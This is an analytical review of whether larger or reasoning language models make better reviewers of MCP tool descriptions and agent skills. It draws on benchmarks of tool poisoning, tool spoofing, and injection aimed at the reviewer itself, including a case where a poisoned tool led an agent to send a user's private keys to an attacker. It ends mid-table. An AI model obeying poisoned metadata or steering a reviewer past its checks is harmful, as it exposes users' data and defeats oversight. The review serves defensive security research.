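# Larger and reasoning models as reviewers of tool metadata: detection and susceptibility to injection

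## What does a reviewer of tool metadata do, and how can it miss an attack?

An AI agent is a language model that acts for a user by calling tools, which are programs that do things like search a database or send an email. The model learns what each tool does from its metadata, which the tool's developer writes and which includes a name, a description, notes on the parameters and a schema for the inputs. Anyone who can write or alter the metadata controls text that the agent reads, so some companies have a second language model, the reviewer, read it first and decide whether it is malicious. The reviewer reads the same hostile text as the agent it protects, so the text could manipulate the reviewer too.

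A larger model, or one that reasons before it answers, probably understands a deceptive tool description better. It may also follow instructions more faithfully, including those an attacker has hidden in the text under review. Whether it makes a better reviewer depends on the size of each effect, and a single detection score doesn't separate the two.

### How a description reaches the agent

Agents commonly fetch tool metadata over the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024. The US National Security Agency (NSA), in *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), calls it the de facto standard for communication among AI-driven services. The application that runs the agent connects to a server and sends a `tools/list` request, and the server replies with a list of its tools. Under the protocol's specification (Model Context Protocol,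 *Tools*, 2026), each entry has a name, a description and an input schema, and may also have a display title, icons, an output schema and annotations about the tool's behaviour. Before the user asks for anything, the application loads this text into the model's context, often into the system prompt, which holds the agent's standing instructions.

The model has typically read every description from every connected server before it starts work, and nothing in its context reliably separates a description from an instruction. Microsoft (2026), in a post on attacks against business agents, argues that a change to a tool's metadata can redirect an agent as effectively as a change to its system prompt. Descriptions have to guide the model's behaviour to some extent, so an application can't just strip out everything that does. For example, the Model Context Protocol specification advises developers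 to state in a description how long a stored shopping basket lasts, so that the model can take this into account.

The security company Invariant Labs named the abuse of this channel "tool poisoning" in April 2025. Its *MCP Security Notification* (2025) reports a demonstration in which a tool described as adding two numbers led the coding agent Cursor to send the user's private keys to the attacker's server. In another, a poisoned description on one server made the agent send emails to the attacker through a trusted email tool on a different server. A poisoned tool can have this effect without ever running. Cursor's confirmation dialog also hid most of what the agent was sending.

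Few poisoned descriptions have been found in public use, and the counts are rough. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) identified six cases among suspicious descriptions in the registry mcp.so. *Evaluating a Layered Prompt-Injection Defence for the Model Context Protocol* (2026) cites a scan of 83 randomly chosen servers that found tool poisoning in 5.5%, which is four or five servers. Most of what a reviewer reads is therefore harmless, which strongly affects how useful its warnings are.

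### Where a reviewer sits

A reviewer can check a server before a registry lists it for download. The security firm Trail of Bits is sceptical of relying on this. According to its *We built the security layer MCP always needed* (2025), registries have no standard or even conventional process for reviewing code, and no agreed list of attacks to look for.

A reviewer can also work at installation, when a user or a company scans a server before using it. Cisco's *MCP Scanner*, an open-source program, can query a live server or read a saved file of tool definitions, so a company can build the scan into its software pipeline. But the scan covers only the version that existed when it ran. Microsoft describes a pattern in which a finance team approves an outside invoice-checking service, and the service's developer later alters the description. The agent then starts attaching a summary of unpaid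 invoices to its calls. In configurations that don't require fresh approval for changed descriptions, nobody reviews the new text. The NSA also warns about servers that change after approval.

The last place for review is the connection between agent and server, where a proxy checks messages as they pass. Trail of Bits built a wrapper that blocks all of a new server's tools until the user approves the server's configuration, and afterwards blocks any tool whose description changes. A model can advise the user during approval. Repeated approvals will tire the user if a server updates often, so the firm recommends central review by security engineers for such servers instead. The NSA considers MCP-aware proxies in general to be limited and still maturing.

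The model's task is much the same in all three places, but the time available differs. A registry can let a slow model run overnight, whereas at a proxy someone is waiting while the model reviews.

### One review, from prompt to verdict

An invented tool called `library_hours` can serve as an example. It takes a branch name and a date, and its description is "Returns the opening hours of a public library branch on a given date". A review of it might go as follows.

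1. The harness, meaning the fixed prompt and the software around the model, sets the task. It tells the model to look for hidden instructions and for requests for data that the tool doesn't need, and to answer in a fixed format.
2. The harness inserts the metadata, ideally in a marked block with a note that the block is material to analyse.
3. The model may write out some reasoning. A tool for opening hours needs a branch and a date, this one requests nothing else, and the description doesn't mention other tools or files.
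4. The model returns its verdict, "safe".

Cisco's scanner reports this kind of verdict for each tool, with a severity and the names of any threats. Besides using a language model, it can apply YARA rules, which match text against known malicious patterns, and call a commercial detection service. *MCP-DPT* (2026), a survey of MCP defences, describes a layered design in which pattern matching and a small trained detector come first and a language model decides only the uncertain cases. Accuracy figures for products like these measure the whole pipeline, so they can overstate or understate the accuracy of the language model inside it.

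### Recall, false positives and attack success

Recall is the share of malicious items that the reviewer flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of benign items it flags. Neither is informative alone, since a reviewer that flags everything has perfect recall but also a false-positive rate of 100%.

In *Scan Before You Install*, Gandhi, Aviv and colleagues (2026) tested scanners on 556 labelled agent skills, which are installable packages of instructions and scripts. Scanners review these skills much as they review tool metadata. Their own scanner had a recall of 95.90% and a false-positive rate of 4.22%. Another scanner, SkillSieve, had a much lower false-positive rate of 0.60%, but its recall was only 55.38%.

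The false-positive rate can vary widely with the choice of model. Help Net Security's *AI-Infra-Guard* describes a scanner from Tencent's Zhuque Lab that uses a language model to judge whether each skill looks malicious. On a public set of 5,520 labelled samples, the false-positive rate ranged from 1.20% to 18.67% depending on the model. In a hypothetical registry of 1,000 skills, 50 of them malicious, a reviewer with 90% recall would catch 45 malicious skills. It would also flag about 11 clean skills at the low rate and about 177 at the high rate, where about four in five flags would be false. Help Net Security interprets the high rate as close to one wasted flag in five, but 18.67% is a share of the clean skills, not of the flags.

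Attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the attacked model does what the attacker wanted. *MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of poisoned tool descriptions built on 45 real MCP servers, counts a success only when the agent calls a legitimate tool to carry out the malicious action, and it excludes invalid outputs from the total. An attack on a reviewer would succeed if the reviewer judged a malicious tool safe, so the success rate for one kind of attack can't substitute for the other. Wang and colleagues found that more capable agents often obey poisoned descriptions more readily, but those agents were carrying out a user's request and had not been told to judge the text.

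### Two kinds of miss

If somebody has poisoned the library tool and the reviewer still returns "safe", the model may have failed to recognise the text as malicious, perhaps because the harmful part looked like an ordinary usage note. This is called a detection miss. The verdict may instead have been injected, meaning that the text contained something aimed at the reviewer that steered it away from flagging the tool when it otherwise would have.

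Detection misses and injected verdicts look identical in a scanner's log, but they need different remedies. A reviewer model with better understanding should miss fewer attacks. Preventing injected verdicts requires a model that is harder to steer, or a harness that separates the reviewed text from the instructions. Zhuque Lab puts file and tool content in a delimited block for this reason. Its team told Help Net Security that the change significantly reduces naive to moderate injection, but called it "a mitigation, not a formal guarantee".

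A simple formula combines the two:

**miss rate = m + (1 − m) × i**

Here m is the chance that the reviewer fails to recognise the attack, and i is the chance that the text steers a reviewer that would otherwise have recognised it. A fraction m of attacks gets through unrecognised, and a fraction i of the remaining 1 − m gets through by injection. Recall is therefore (1 − m) × (1 − i), so it is high only when both m and i are low.

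The figures in this table are invented, to show how the trade-off behaves.

| Reviewer | m | i | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 0.30 | 0.02 | 31.4% |
| Large model, fairly resistant | 0.05 | 0.10 | 14.5% |
| Large model, easily steered | 0.05 | 0.30 | 33.5% |

The large model has the same miss rate as the small one when 0.05 + 0.95 × i = 0.314, which gives i ≈ 0.28. With these numbers, the large model could be about fourteen times as easy to steer as the small one and still miss no more attacks. It has this margin only because the small model detects poorly, so the case for a large reviewer is weakest where small models already detect well. If the small model had m = 0.10 instead, its miss rate would be 11.8%, and the large model would lose its advantage once its i passed about 0.07.

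The overall miss rate also depends on how many attackers address the reviewer. If only one poisoned description in ten did so, the easily steered large model would miss about 7.9% of them overall and the small one 30.1%. But an attacker who knows that a model reads the metadata has good reason to address it, and the relevant miss rate is then 33.5%.

The values m and i may not be independent. Developers of harmless tools have little reason to address a reviewer in the metadata, so an attempt to steer the reviewer could reveal the attack and lower m. The formula still holds if m and i both come from the same kind of attack.

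### Why many tests measure only m

The poisoned descriptions in *MCPTox* are written to make an agent call a tool, and they contain no request for a clean verdict from a reviewer. A reviewer usually has no tools to misuse and no user task to hijack. It might still follow the embedded instructions, so i isn't strictly zero, but i is probably small, which would put the measured recall close to 1 − m.

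Some evidence suggests that attack text works less well outside the setting it was written for. Wang and colleagues took payloads that earlier benchmarks had hidden in tool results and placed them in tool descriptions. The attack success rate dropped to nearly 0%, even though both versions targeted agents and only the position of the text had changed. A payload's success against an agent should be even weaker evidence that it would work against a reviewer, which has a different task.

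The same caution applies to scanner results. Gandhi and colleagues set five research questions for their scanner, covering its accuracy on single skills in public repositories and on labelled benchmarks, risks from combinations of skills, the contribution of each component, and repairs. None concerns a skill written to steer the scanner's own model. Their 95.90% result is good evidence that m is low on that benchmark, but i could still have almost any value.

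Measuring i requires a paired test. The researcher first gives the reviewer poisoned descriptions that contain no text aimed at it, and keeps those it flags. The researcher then adds such text to the same descriptions and runs the reviewer again. The share it now judges clean is an estimate of i. Since a model's verdict can vary between identical runs, each version needs several repetitions to avoid mistaking random variation for an effect of the added text.

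### What "larger" and "reasoning" mean

"Larger" most literally means having more parameters, the numerical weights that a model learns in training. Researchers can compare models this way when the developer publishes the count, as Alibaba does for its open Qwen3 family. Even then, some models have two counts, one for all their weights and one for the part they use to process each word.

Developers of closed models generally don't publish parameter counts, but outsiders can compare the models by price tier or by general capability, meaning scores on broad benchmarks. *SkillSecurer* (2026), for example, compares skill scanners that run on the closed model Claude Sonnet 5 and records the number of calls, the tokens and the cost. Price is a decent guide to size among models that one developer sells at the same time. It is a poor guide across developers or years, because prices also reflect margins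 and hardware, and a cheap new model may outperform an expensive old one. A finding that "larger" closed models review better therefore shows only that more expensive or more capable models do, and better training could explain it as easily as size.

A reasoning model writes intermediate reasoning before its answer because its developer trained it to do so, or because the user has switched on a mode for it. An ordinary model prompted to think step by step also writes intermediate text, but the training behind that text is different and the text is often much shorter, so results from such prompts may not apply to reasoning models. Comparing a reasoning model with a different model doesn't cleanly isolate the effect of reasoning, because the two may also differ in size, data and safety training. A better comparison uses the same weights with reasoning on and off, as Wang and colleagues did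 with Qwen3 agents.

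## Do larger models catch more poisoned tool descriptions?

In *MCP-ITP*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave the same poisoned descriptions to Qwen3-14b, an open Alibaba model with 14 billion parameters, and o1-mini, a closed reasoning model from OpenAI, and counted how many each one flagged. They rank o1-mini above even the larger Qwen3-32b, and it flagged more descriptions than Qwen3-14b. But the scanning method used with the model made a far bigger difference than the choice of model.

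### Two reviewers and two scanning methods

This test uses "implicit" tool poisoning, in which a poisoned tool's description leads the agent to call a legitimate tool with more dangerous permissions. The legitimate tool does the harm, and the poisoned tool never runs. Li and colleagues took the 548 such cases in MCPTox, a benchmark from Wang and colleagues, which come with hand-written descriptions. They also used software to produce optimised descriptions for the same cases, revised to mislead agents more often and to look harmless to a reviewer.

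The reviewers ran under two methods, Tencent's scanner AI-Infra-Guard and one that the paper calls "Oracle" but doesn't describe. The table gives the share of poisoned descriptions flagged.

| Descriptions | Reviewer model | AI-Infra-Guard | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised | Qwen3-14b | 0.3% | 22.0% |
| Optimised | o1-mini | 1.0% | 31.4% |
| Hand-written | o1-mini | 17.2% | 77.4% |

Replacing Qwen3-14b with o1-mini raised recall on the optimised descriptions by 0.7 percentage points under AI-Infra-Guard and 9.4 points under Oracle. Replacing AI-Infra-Guard with Oracle raised it by 21.7 points for Qwen3-14b and 30.4 points for o1-mini. Qwen3-14b, the weaker model, caught more than twenty times as many of these descriptions under Oracle as o1-mini did under AI-Infra-Guard. On the hand-written descriptions, switching from AI-Infra-Guard to Oracle raised o1-mini's recall by 60 points.

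The 0.7-point gap is at most about four cases out of 548, so it could easily be chance. The 9.4-point gap is harder to attribute to chance. Li and colleagues also list as a limitation of their attack that stronger reviewer models still detect it more often.

It is less clear that size or capability explains the gap. OpenAI hasn't published o1-mini's parameter count, and the two models differ in developer and training. They may also differ in reasoning, since the detection results list Qwen3-14b without the plus sign that the paper uses for Qwen3 models with reasoning mode on. The software that optimised the descriptions also used Qwen3-8b as its practice reviewer. Qwen3-14b comes from the same family and probably shares some of its weaknesses, so its lower score may partly reflect descriptions optimised against a similar model.

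The false-positive rate is also missing for both methods, so even the 77.4% could come from a scanner that flags most clean descriptions too. Similarly, o1-mini's advantage could reflect a tendency to flag more descriptions of every kind. This is a realistic worry for AI-Infra-Guard, whose false-positive rate on agent skills varied widely with the model. A single line in the harness can also shift the threshold for flagging. For example, the practice reviewer's prompt included an instruction to answer "no" when unsure, which would lower both recall and false positives.

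More capable agents in the same study also obeyed the poisoned descriptions more often, but they weren't acting as reviewers.

### When the text contains no visible instruction

An implicitly poisoned description still contains an instruction to call another tool, which a reviewer could detect. *Spoofing the Toolbox* (Dai, Sun and Tao, 2026) studies tool spoofing, an attack that needs no such instruction. The attacker publishes a tool that does the same job as a legitimate one and describes it so that agents prefer it. The harm is in the tool's code, and the agent sees only the message the tool returns, so it can't tell what else the tool did.

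Dai and colleagues ran five detectors on tool descriptions from five attacks. MCP-Scanner, MCP-Shield and MCP-Guard each combine several components, including keyword rules and prompts to a language model. MCP-Guard also uses a small trained classifier. GAPMA-D and "LLM Detector" use only a prompt. These are the shares flagged on TSABench, a benchmark the researchers built from 144 real MCP tools.

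| Detector | Emphasis tag | ToolHijacker | GAPMA | AMA | TSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Scanner | 100% | 2.12% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| MCP-Shield | 100% | 0% | 0% | 2.12% | 0% |
| MCP-Guard | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GAPMA-D | 4.25% | 8.51% | 0% | 0% | 4.25% |
| LLM Detector | 90.1% | 85.3% | 0.1% | 0% | 0% |

The emphasis-tag attack puts a conspicuous label around an ordinary description, and ToolHijacker openly directs the agent to choose the tool. GAPMA, AMA and TSA (the researchers' own attack) mostly make the tool sound attractive. Nearly every detector scored 0% on GAPMA and AMA, and the few exceptions are tiny. The rates move in steps of about 2.1 points, which suggests 47 descriptions per test, so 2.12% would be one flagged description. Results were similar on a second benchmark, MetaTool, where the highest detection rate for TSA was 6.36%, from MCP-Guard.

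The results for ToolHijacker repeat the pattern from *MCP-ITP*. MCP-Shield flagged none of these descriptions on either benchmark, even though its judge was Claude Sonnet 4, a capable commercial model. LLM Detector, using a simple prompt, flagged 85.3% on TSABench and 78.7% on MetaTool. Dai and colleagues don't name the model behind LLM Detector, so a better model could explain part of the difference.

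Could a much larger model have caught the descriptions that scored 0%? There is a limit on any reviewer that reads only the description:

**recall − false-positive rate ≤ D**

D is the total variation distance between the descriptions that attackers write and those that honest developers write. It is 0 if the two groups write the same texts equally often, and 1 if their texts never overlap. A reviewer flags some set of texts. Its recall is the probability that an attacker's text is in that set, and its false-positive rate is the probability that an honest developer's text is. D is by definition the largest gap between those two probabilities for any set of texts, so no reviewer's recall can exceed its false-positive rate by more than D.

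If D is 0.05, a reviewer with a false-positive rate of 2% can have a recall of at most 7%. A larger model may get closer to that limit than a small one, but it can't raise the limit.

Nobody knows D for spoofed descriptions, though a small human study by Dai and colleagues suggests that it may be low. Twenty participants ranked descriptions from 1, the most suspicious, to 6, the least. Honest descriptions had an average rank of 4.03, compared with 4.00 for TSA's, 3.90 for GAPMA's and 3.81 for AMA's. Only the emphasis tag and ToolHijacker looked significantly more suspicious than the honest originals.

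I wouldn't be a safe inference that no model could do better.

Twenty people recruited online are not enough evidence for that conclusion. A model might detect traces too faint for people to notice, such as a habit of praising the tool's reliability. But honest developers praise their tools too, and an attacker can remove a trace once reviewers start looking for it.

Where a larger model alone wouldn't help, a registry could help by showing the reviewer the tool's code, its publisher and any existing tools with nearly the same description. A close copy of a popular tool from an unknown publisher warrants further review, even if every sentence in its description is harmless. A larger model might again have an advantage here, because judging that evidence takes understanding.

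Dai and colleagues also tried PromptLocate, a prompt-injection detector, but it flagged every benign tool description and they excluded it from the comparison. They attribute this to the instruction-like text that tool descriptions inherently contain. A useful reviewer therefore has to judge whether an instruction makes sense for that particular tool, not just detect it. The paper reports no false-positive rates for the other five detectors.

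### The single guard model in COPEX

*COPEX* (Birhan, Rostamzadeh and colleagues, 2026) tests nine models as agents, not as reviewers, on 25 types of attack against MCP systems. The attacks succeeded 64.4% of the time on average, ranging from 44.3% against Claude Opus 4.7 to 81.6% against Grok 4.3. In one attack, a poisoned description induces unnecessary tool calls. It never worked on the two agents with about 3 billion parameters, and it worked on the other seven between 40% and 80% of the time. The two small agents may have recognised the attack or been too weak to carry it out, so their scores don't show whether they would have flagged the description.

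Birhan and colleagues tested only one reviewer, a small Anthropic model called Claude Haiku 4.5, with four agents on eight attacks. This "context scanner" read each tool's schema when the tool was registered and each tool response before it reached the agent, and answered "allow" or "block". If it blocked a schema, the system removed the tool.

| Agent | Attack success, no scanning | Attack success, context scanning |
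|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.0% | 42.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 80.0% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 85.0% | 62.5% |
| Grok 4.3 | 87.5% | 60.0% |

The guard was the same in every row, so the differences between rows don't compare reviewers. On average, context scanning reduced attack success from 80.6% to 53.8%. That looks like a solid result for a small reviewer, but the average hides where the reduction came from. Averaging the four agents for each attack gives these figures:

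| Attack | No scanning | Context scanning |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned description induces needless tool calls | 75% | 75% |
| Poisoned description alters the user's parameters | 55% | 50% |
| Look-alike tool | 60% | 60% |
| Look-alike server | 90% | 95% |
| Schema doesn't match what the tool does | 85% | 0% |
| Server changes its tools after the start | 85% | 15% |
| Social engineering exposes the list of internal tools | 95% | 35% |
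| Network attack redirects the connection | 100% | 100% |

The guard made almost no difference to the two attacks that work through poisoned descriptions. Each figure comes from 20 runs, so the drop from 55% to 50% is a difference of one run. The guard also made no useful difference to look-alike tools and servers, which is consistent with reviewers' limited ability to detect attacks in text without visible instructions. No reviewer of text could have stopped the network attack, because nothing about it appears in the text.

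Even the drop from 85% to 0% is hard to attribute to the guard reading schemas. A separate scanner that read only the user's request also brought that attack down to 0%, so the guard may have reacted to something else in the scenario. The defence test contains only attacks, so a guard that blocked every tool would have done well, and we can't tell how many harmless tools Haiku 4.5 would have blocked.

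*COPEX* compares two models in a different judging role, deciding whether certain attacks had succeeded. Haiku 4.5 judged the trials first, and GPT-5.5 then scored the same trials again. They agreed on 84.2% of 1,892 trials. Without a set of correct answers, the comparison doesn't establish which judge was better.

### Vetting descriptions with GPT-4

The same confusion of roles can arise with *Securing the Model Context Protocol*, in which Jamshidi, Nafi and colleagues (2025) report "block rates" for GPT-4, DeepSeek and a model they call Llama-3.5. These rates are the shares of tool calls that each model stopped while working as an agent.

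| Situation | GPT-4 | DeepSeek | Llama-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool poisoning | 60% | 49% | 42% |
| Malicious tool influences a trusted one | 85% | 97% | 75% |
| Description changes after approval | 73% | 64% | 59% |
| Benign tool | 10% | 5% | 3% |

GPT-4 blocked the most poisoned tools, but it also blocked the most benign ones, so some of its lead may come from blocking more tools overall rather than from better distinguishing poisoned tools from benign ones. The ranking also depends on the attack, as DeepSeek did best when a malicious tool influenced a trusted one.

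Elsewhere in the paper, Jamshidi and colleagues give false-positive rates of 91.3%, 97.3% and 95.0% for the same three models. They calculate these as one minus the block rate on benign tools, which is the share of benign calls that the model allowed. The low figures for benign tools are probably the right ones, but the two sets don't match exactly even after correcting for this.

In this study, a separate model reviews each description before the agent receives it. The researchers tested this step only in a set-up with GPT-4. Adding the reviewer raised the block rate for tool poisoning from 41.2% to 63.6% and the response time from 4.83 to 5.87 seconds. The block rate was 51.5% with fixed rules, 47.0% with cryptographic signatures, and 72.2% with all three defences together.

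The 63.6% includes attacks that the agent would have blocked anyway, so it is an upper limit on the reviewer's own recall. If the agent and the reviewer caught attacks independently, the reviewer caught about 38%, since 1 − (0.364 / 0.588) ≈ 0.38. This estimate is rough, and the 41.2% baseline is hard to reconcile with the 60% that GPT-4 scored on tool poisoning in the main test. The result is reasonable evidence that adding a reviewer helps, but it can't show whether a larger reviewer would help more.

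### What these tests lack

Sorting the models by role leaves very little evidence about size.

| Study | Named reviewers | Role of the other models | Comparison between reviewer models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Qwen3-14b, o1-mini | Agents | Yes, two models |
| Dai and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4, inside MCP-Shield | Agents | No, only between detectors |
| Birhan and colleagues | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Agents | No |
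| Jamshidi and colleagues | GPT-4 set-up | Agents | No |

None of the named reviewers is a current frontier model. Birhan and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 as agents, but not as guards. Replacing Haiku 4.5 with either model would have shown whether a stronger guard could stop the two poisoned-description attacks that Haiku 4.5 let through.

These tests also don't compare several sizes from one model family. Li and colleagues ran Qwen3 agents with 8, 32 and 235 billion parameters, so they already had most of the models needed for this comparison. A good test would have each size review the same poisoned and clean descriptions in the same harness, with reasoning on and off. The poisoned descriptions should be developed against a reviewer from a different family, so that no size starts at a disadvantage.

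None of the four studies was designed to test text that addresses the reviewer and argues that the tool is safe. The optimised descriptions in *MCP-ITP* come closest, because software revised them in response to a reviewer's verdicts. But the revisions were meant to make the descriptions look harmless, so the resulting misses are mostly failures to detect poisoning rather than signs of susceptibility to injection.

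This gap could reverse the one comparison that favours the stronger model. Under Oracle, o1-mini flagged 31.4% of the optimised descriptions and Qwen3-14b flagged 22.0%. If added text stopped o1-mini from flagging 30% of the descriptions it would otherwise flag, and had no such effect on Qwen3-14b, o1-mini's recall would fall to 22.0%, the same as Qwen3-14b's.

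## What do tests on agent skills and software packages show about model size?

Tests on agent skills and software packages are the closest substitute for the missing tests on tool descriptions. The task is almost the same, and researchers have tried many more reviewer models on it, including several from 2026. These tests also include benign items, so they give false-positive rates, which most tests on tool descriptions lack.

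Tests on skills differ from tests on tool descriptions mainly in their input. A tool description is often a few sentences long, whereas a skill can contain a file of instructions, scripts, configuration files and a list of other software to install. The code gives a reviewer evidence that a description lacks, such as a command that uploads a password file. However, a skill also contains more harmless material that looks like an attack. *Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) points out that reading a file of stored settings and passwords may be normal for a skill that manages configuration but suspicious for an unrelated one. False-positive rates could therefore be higher on skills than on tool descriptions, while recall could be higher or lower.

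None of these tests separately measures how text addressed to the reviewer affects its verdict, so they are mostly about detection misses.

### Nine models in the same scanner

Yang and colleagues at Tencent's Zhuque Lab tested the lab's scanner, AI-Infra-Guard, on SkillTrustBench, the lab's own benchmark of agent skills. They ran the scanner with nine base models, using the same audit instructions each time.

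This harness helps the base model a lot. The scanner first indexes the skill's files and searches them for warning signs, such as hidden instructions or commands that download and run a program. The model then explores the files with a restricted set of tools, without running the skill, and compares what the skill does with its stated purpose. A Tencent threat-intelligence service supplies information about suspicious web addresses and files. The verdict is "normal", "suspicious" or "malicious", and the benchmark counts either "suspicious" or "malicious" as a flag.

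| Base model | Risky skills flagged (of 390) | Recall | Benign skills flagged (of 166) | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 389 | 99.7% | 11 | 6.6% |
| GLM 5.1 | 389 | 99.7% | 12 | 7.2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 376 | 96.4% | 2 | 1.2% |
| Kimi 2.6 | 377 | 96.7% | 4 | 2.4% |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 375 | 96.2% | 5 | 3.0% |
| Hy3 Preview | 373 | 95.6% | 5 | 3.0% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 370 | 94.9% | 9 | 5.4% |
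| Mimo v2.5 | 370 | 94.9% | 11 | 6.6% |
| GPT 5.5 | 386 | 99.0% | 31 | 18.7% |

Yang and colleagues report only the rates, alongside a description of the full benchmark of 5,520 cases. The counts come from comparing those rates with Tencent Zhuque Lab's *SkillTrustBench Leaderboard*, whose public scores use a fixed subset of 556 cases (285 malicious, 105 suspicious and 166 normal). Every recall in the paper equals a whole number divided by 390, the total of malicious and suspicious cases, and every false-positive rate equals a whole number divided by 166, so the paper almost certainly uses the same subset. The false-positive range of 1.20% to 18.67%, which Help Net Security linked to all 5,520 samples, therefore represents 2 to 31 of the 166 normal skills.

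Recall varies little between models, with even the weakest catching 370 of the 390 risky skills, but false alarms vary about fifteenfold. The three models with the highest recall also flagged the most skills overall (400 for Opus 4.6, 401 for GLM 5.1 and 417 for GPT 5.5), while the other six each flagged 378 to 381. Opus 4.6 caught 13 more risky skills than Gemini 3.5 Flash but wrongly flagged 9 more benign ones. Both differences are probably too large to be due to chance, but the differences in recall among the six models with lower recall could easily be.

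Which of the two did better depends on the measure. Yang and colleagues rank the models by F1, which combines recall with precision, the share of flags that are correct:

**F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)**

Opus 4.6 has the highest F1 score, 0.985, and GPT 5.5 has the lowest, 0.957. But 70% of the cases are risky, so a reviewer that flagged everything would score 0.82. Measured by recall minus the false-positive rate, the difference that D limits for tool descriptions, Gemini 3.5 Flash is first at 0.95, Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek v4 Flash are level at 0.93, and GPT 5.5 is again last at 0.80.

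Neither ranking follows price, and the sizes of the closed models are unknown. Gemini 3.5 Flash had the fewest false alarms, although "Flash" is Google's name for its faster, cheaper line. GLM 5.1 matched Opus 4.6 almost exactly, and its tokens cost less than a tenth as much, according to Tencent Zhuque Lab's *Who is the strongest gatekeeper for Agents?*, the post that announced the benchmark. Yang and colleagues conclude that a better base model improves detection without any change to the audit instructions. But GPT 5.5, a strong general model, came last, so this is true at most for models that are better at this particular task.

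The harness may again matter more than the model. Zhuque Lab also compared several scanners that all used DeepSeek v4 Flash. Cisco's skill scanner had a false-positive rate of 24%, compared with 3.0% for AI-Infra-Guard. That 21-point gap is wider than the one between the best and worst of the nine models. Some of it may come from differences in how the benchmark converts each scanner's output into a flag. Zhuque Lab built both the benchmark and AI-Infra-Guard, so the benchmark could favour its own scanner.

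The scores also don't separate clearly malicious skills from "suspicious" ones, Zhuque Lab's term for skills with risky or ambiguous behaviour but no clear malicious intent. Suspicious skills make up more than a quarter of the 390 risky cases. Gemini 3.5 Flash's 14 misses could all be suspicious skills or all be clearly malicious ones, and the difference would matter a great deal to a registry.

### A conflict over first place

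An August 2026 copy of the leaderboard ranks DeepSeek v4 Flash first, with the same F1, precision, recall and false-positive rate that Yang and colleagues report for Claude Opus 4.6. In their paper, DeepSeek v4 Flash caught 14 fewer risky skills than Claude Opus 4.6 and raised 6 fewer false alarms.

Zhuque Lab hasn't published enough to reconcile the two versions. Its announcement agrees with the paper, naming Opus 4.6 and GLM 5.1 as the strongest models and recommending DeepSeek v4 Flash as a cheaper option. The most likely explanation is a mislabelled row on the leaderboard, because a second model would be unlikely to match all four figures. But the paper and the announcement come from the same lab and may rely on the same table, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. If the leaderboard is right, a cheap model has the top score, and there is even less reason to expect an expensive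 model to review better.

### A smaller model with more catches and fewer false alarms

Najjar, Scionis and colleagues (2026), in *Surviving the Router*, found a clearer advantage for a smaller model. They mainly studied the skill router, a program that ranks available skills by how well they fit the user's task. A malicious skill does nothing unless the router selects it, so they optimised skills both to rank first and to make the agent run a harmful script. They then tested whether a scanner could catch these skills before they reached the router.

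Cisco's Skill Scanner and NVIDIA's SkillSpector were each tested with no language model, with Qwen3.8-27B and with GPT-5.4. The Qwen model has 27 billion parameters, and GPT-5.4 is presumably much larger. Each set-up reviewed 24 of the optimised packages and 2,000 benign ones.

| Scanner | Language model | Malicious packages flagged (of 24) | Benign packages flagged (of 2,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
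| Cisco Skill Scanner | None | 0 | 47 (2.35%) |
| Cisco Skill Scanner | Qwen3.8-27B | 18 | 48 (2.40%) |
| Cisco Skill Scanner | GPT-5.4 | 2 | 63 (3.15%) |
| NVIDIA SkillSpector | None | 0 | 56 (2.80%) |
| NVIDIA SkillSpector | Qwen3.8-27B | 19 | 84 (4.20%) |
| NVIDIA SkillSpector | GPT-5.4 | 12 | 162 (8.10%) |

Qwen3.8-27B caught more malicious packages than GPT-5.4 in both scanners and raised fewer false alarms. A stricter flagging threshold for GPT-5.4 can't explain both results. Neither scanner's threshold was tuned for the test, and GPT-5.4 may have detected problems that it rated as minor. Lowering the threshold might raise its recall, but it would also raise its false-positive rate, which is already higher than Qwen3.8-27B's.

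The difference in recall is still weak evidence about size because GPT-5.4 was at a disadvantage. In the main experiments, it both rewrote the malicious skills and served as the agent they had to mislead. The optimisation kept whatever worked on GPT-5.4, so GPT-5.4 may have been less likely to flag the resulting skills when it acted as a reviewer. Qwen3-14b had a similar disadvantage in *MCP-ITP*. Najjar and colleagues also produced skills with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the attacking model, and scanning those would have removed part of the problem.

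The 24 packages also carry the same payload, a harmful script, so a reviewer that recognises it in one package will probably recognise it in most of the others. The ranking might change with a different payload.

The false-positive rates are better evidence because they come from 2,000 benign packages unrelated to the attack. In SkillSpector, GPT-5.4 flagged nearly twice as many of them as Qwen3.8-27B did. GPT 5.5 also had by far the most false alarms on SkillTrustBench, which suggests that OpenAI's recent models may flag too readily in this kind of harness.

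Even the best set-up, Qwen3.8-27B in SkillSpector, missed 5 of the 24 packages. Najjar and colleagues hadn't optimised the packages to evade scanners, so an attacker who did could probably get more of them through.

### Thirteen models on Python packages

The benefit of size can depend on the prompt. Ryan, Khalil and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages*, tested 13 models on files from PyPI, the public registry of Python software. They used five styles of prompt and up to three temperatures, which control how random a model's output is. The models rarely missed malicious files but often flagged benign ones. Recall fell below 50% in 1.6% of the configurations, and precision did so in 51%.

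The table lists the models by size with their F1 scores. With a "zero-shot" prompt, the model must give its verdict without seeing examples. With a "tree of thoughts" prompt, it must first explore several lines of reasoning. The last two columns show the scores averaged over the temperatures.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | All prompts | Zero-shot | Tree of thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 4 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.51 |
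| Qwen-3-4B | 4 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 12 | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Phi-4 | 15 | 0.49 | 0.15 | 0.77 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 20 | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Devstral Small | 24 | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.80 |
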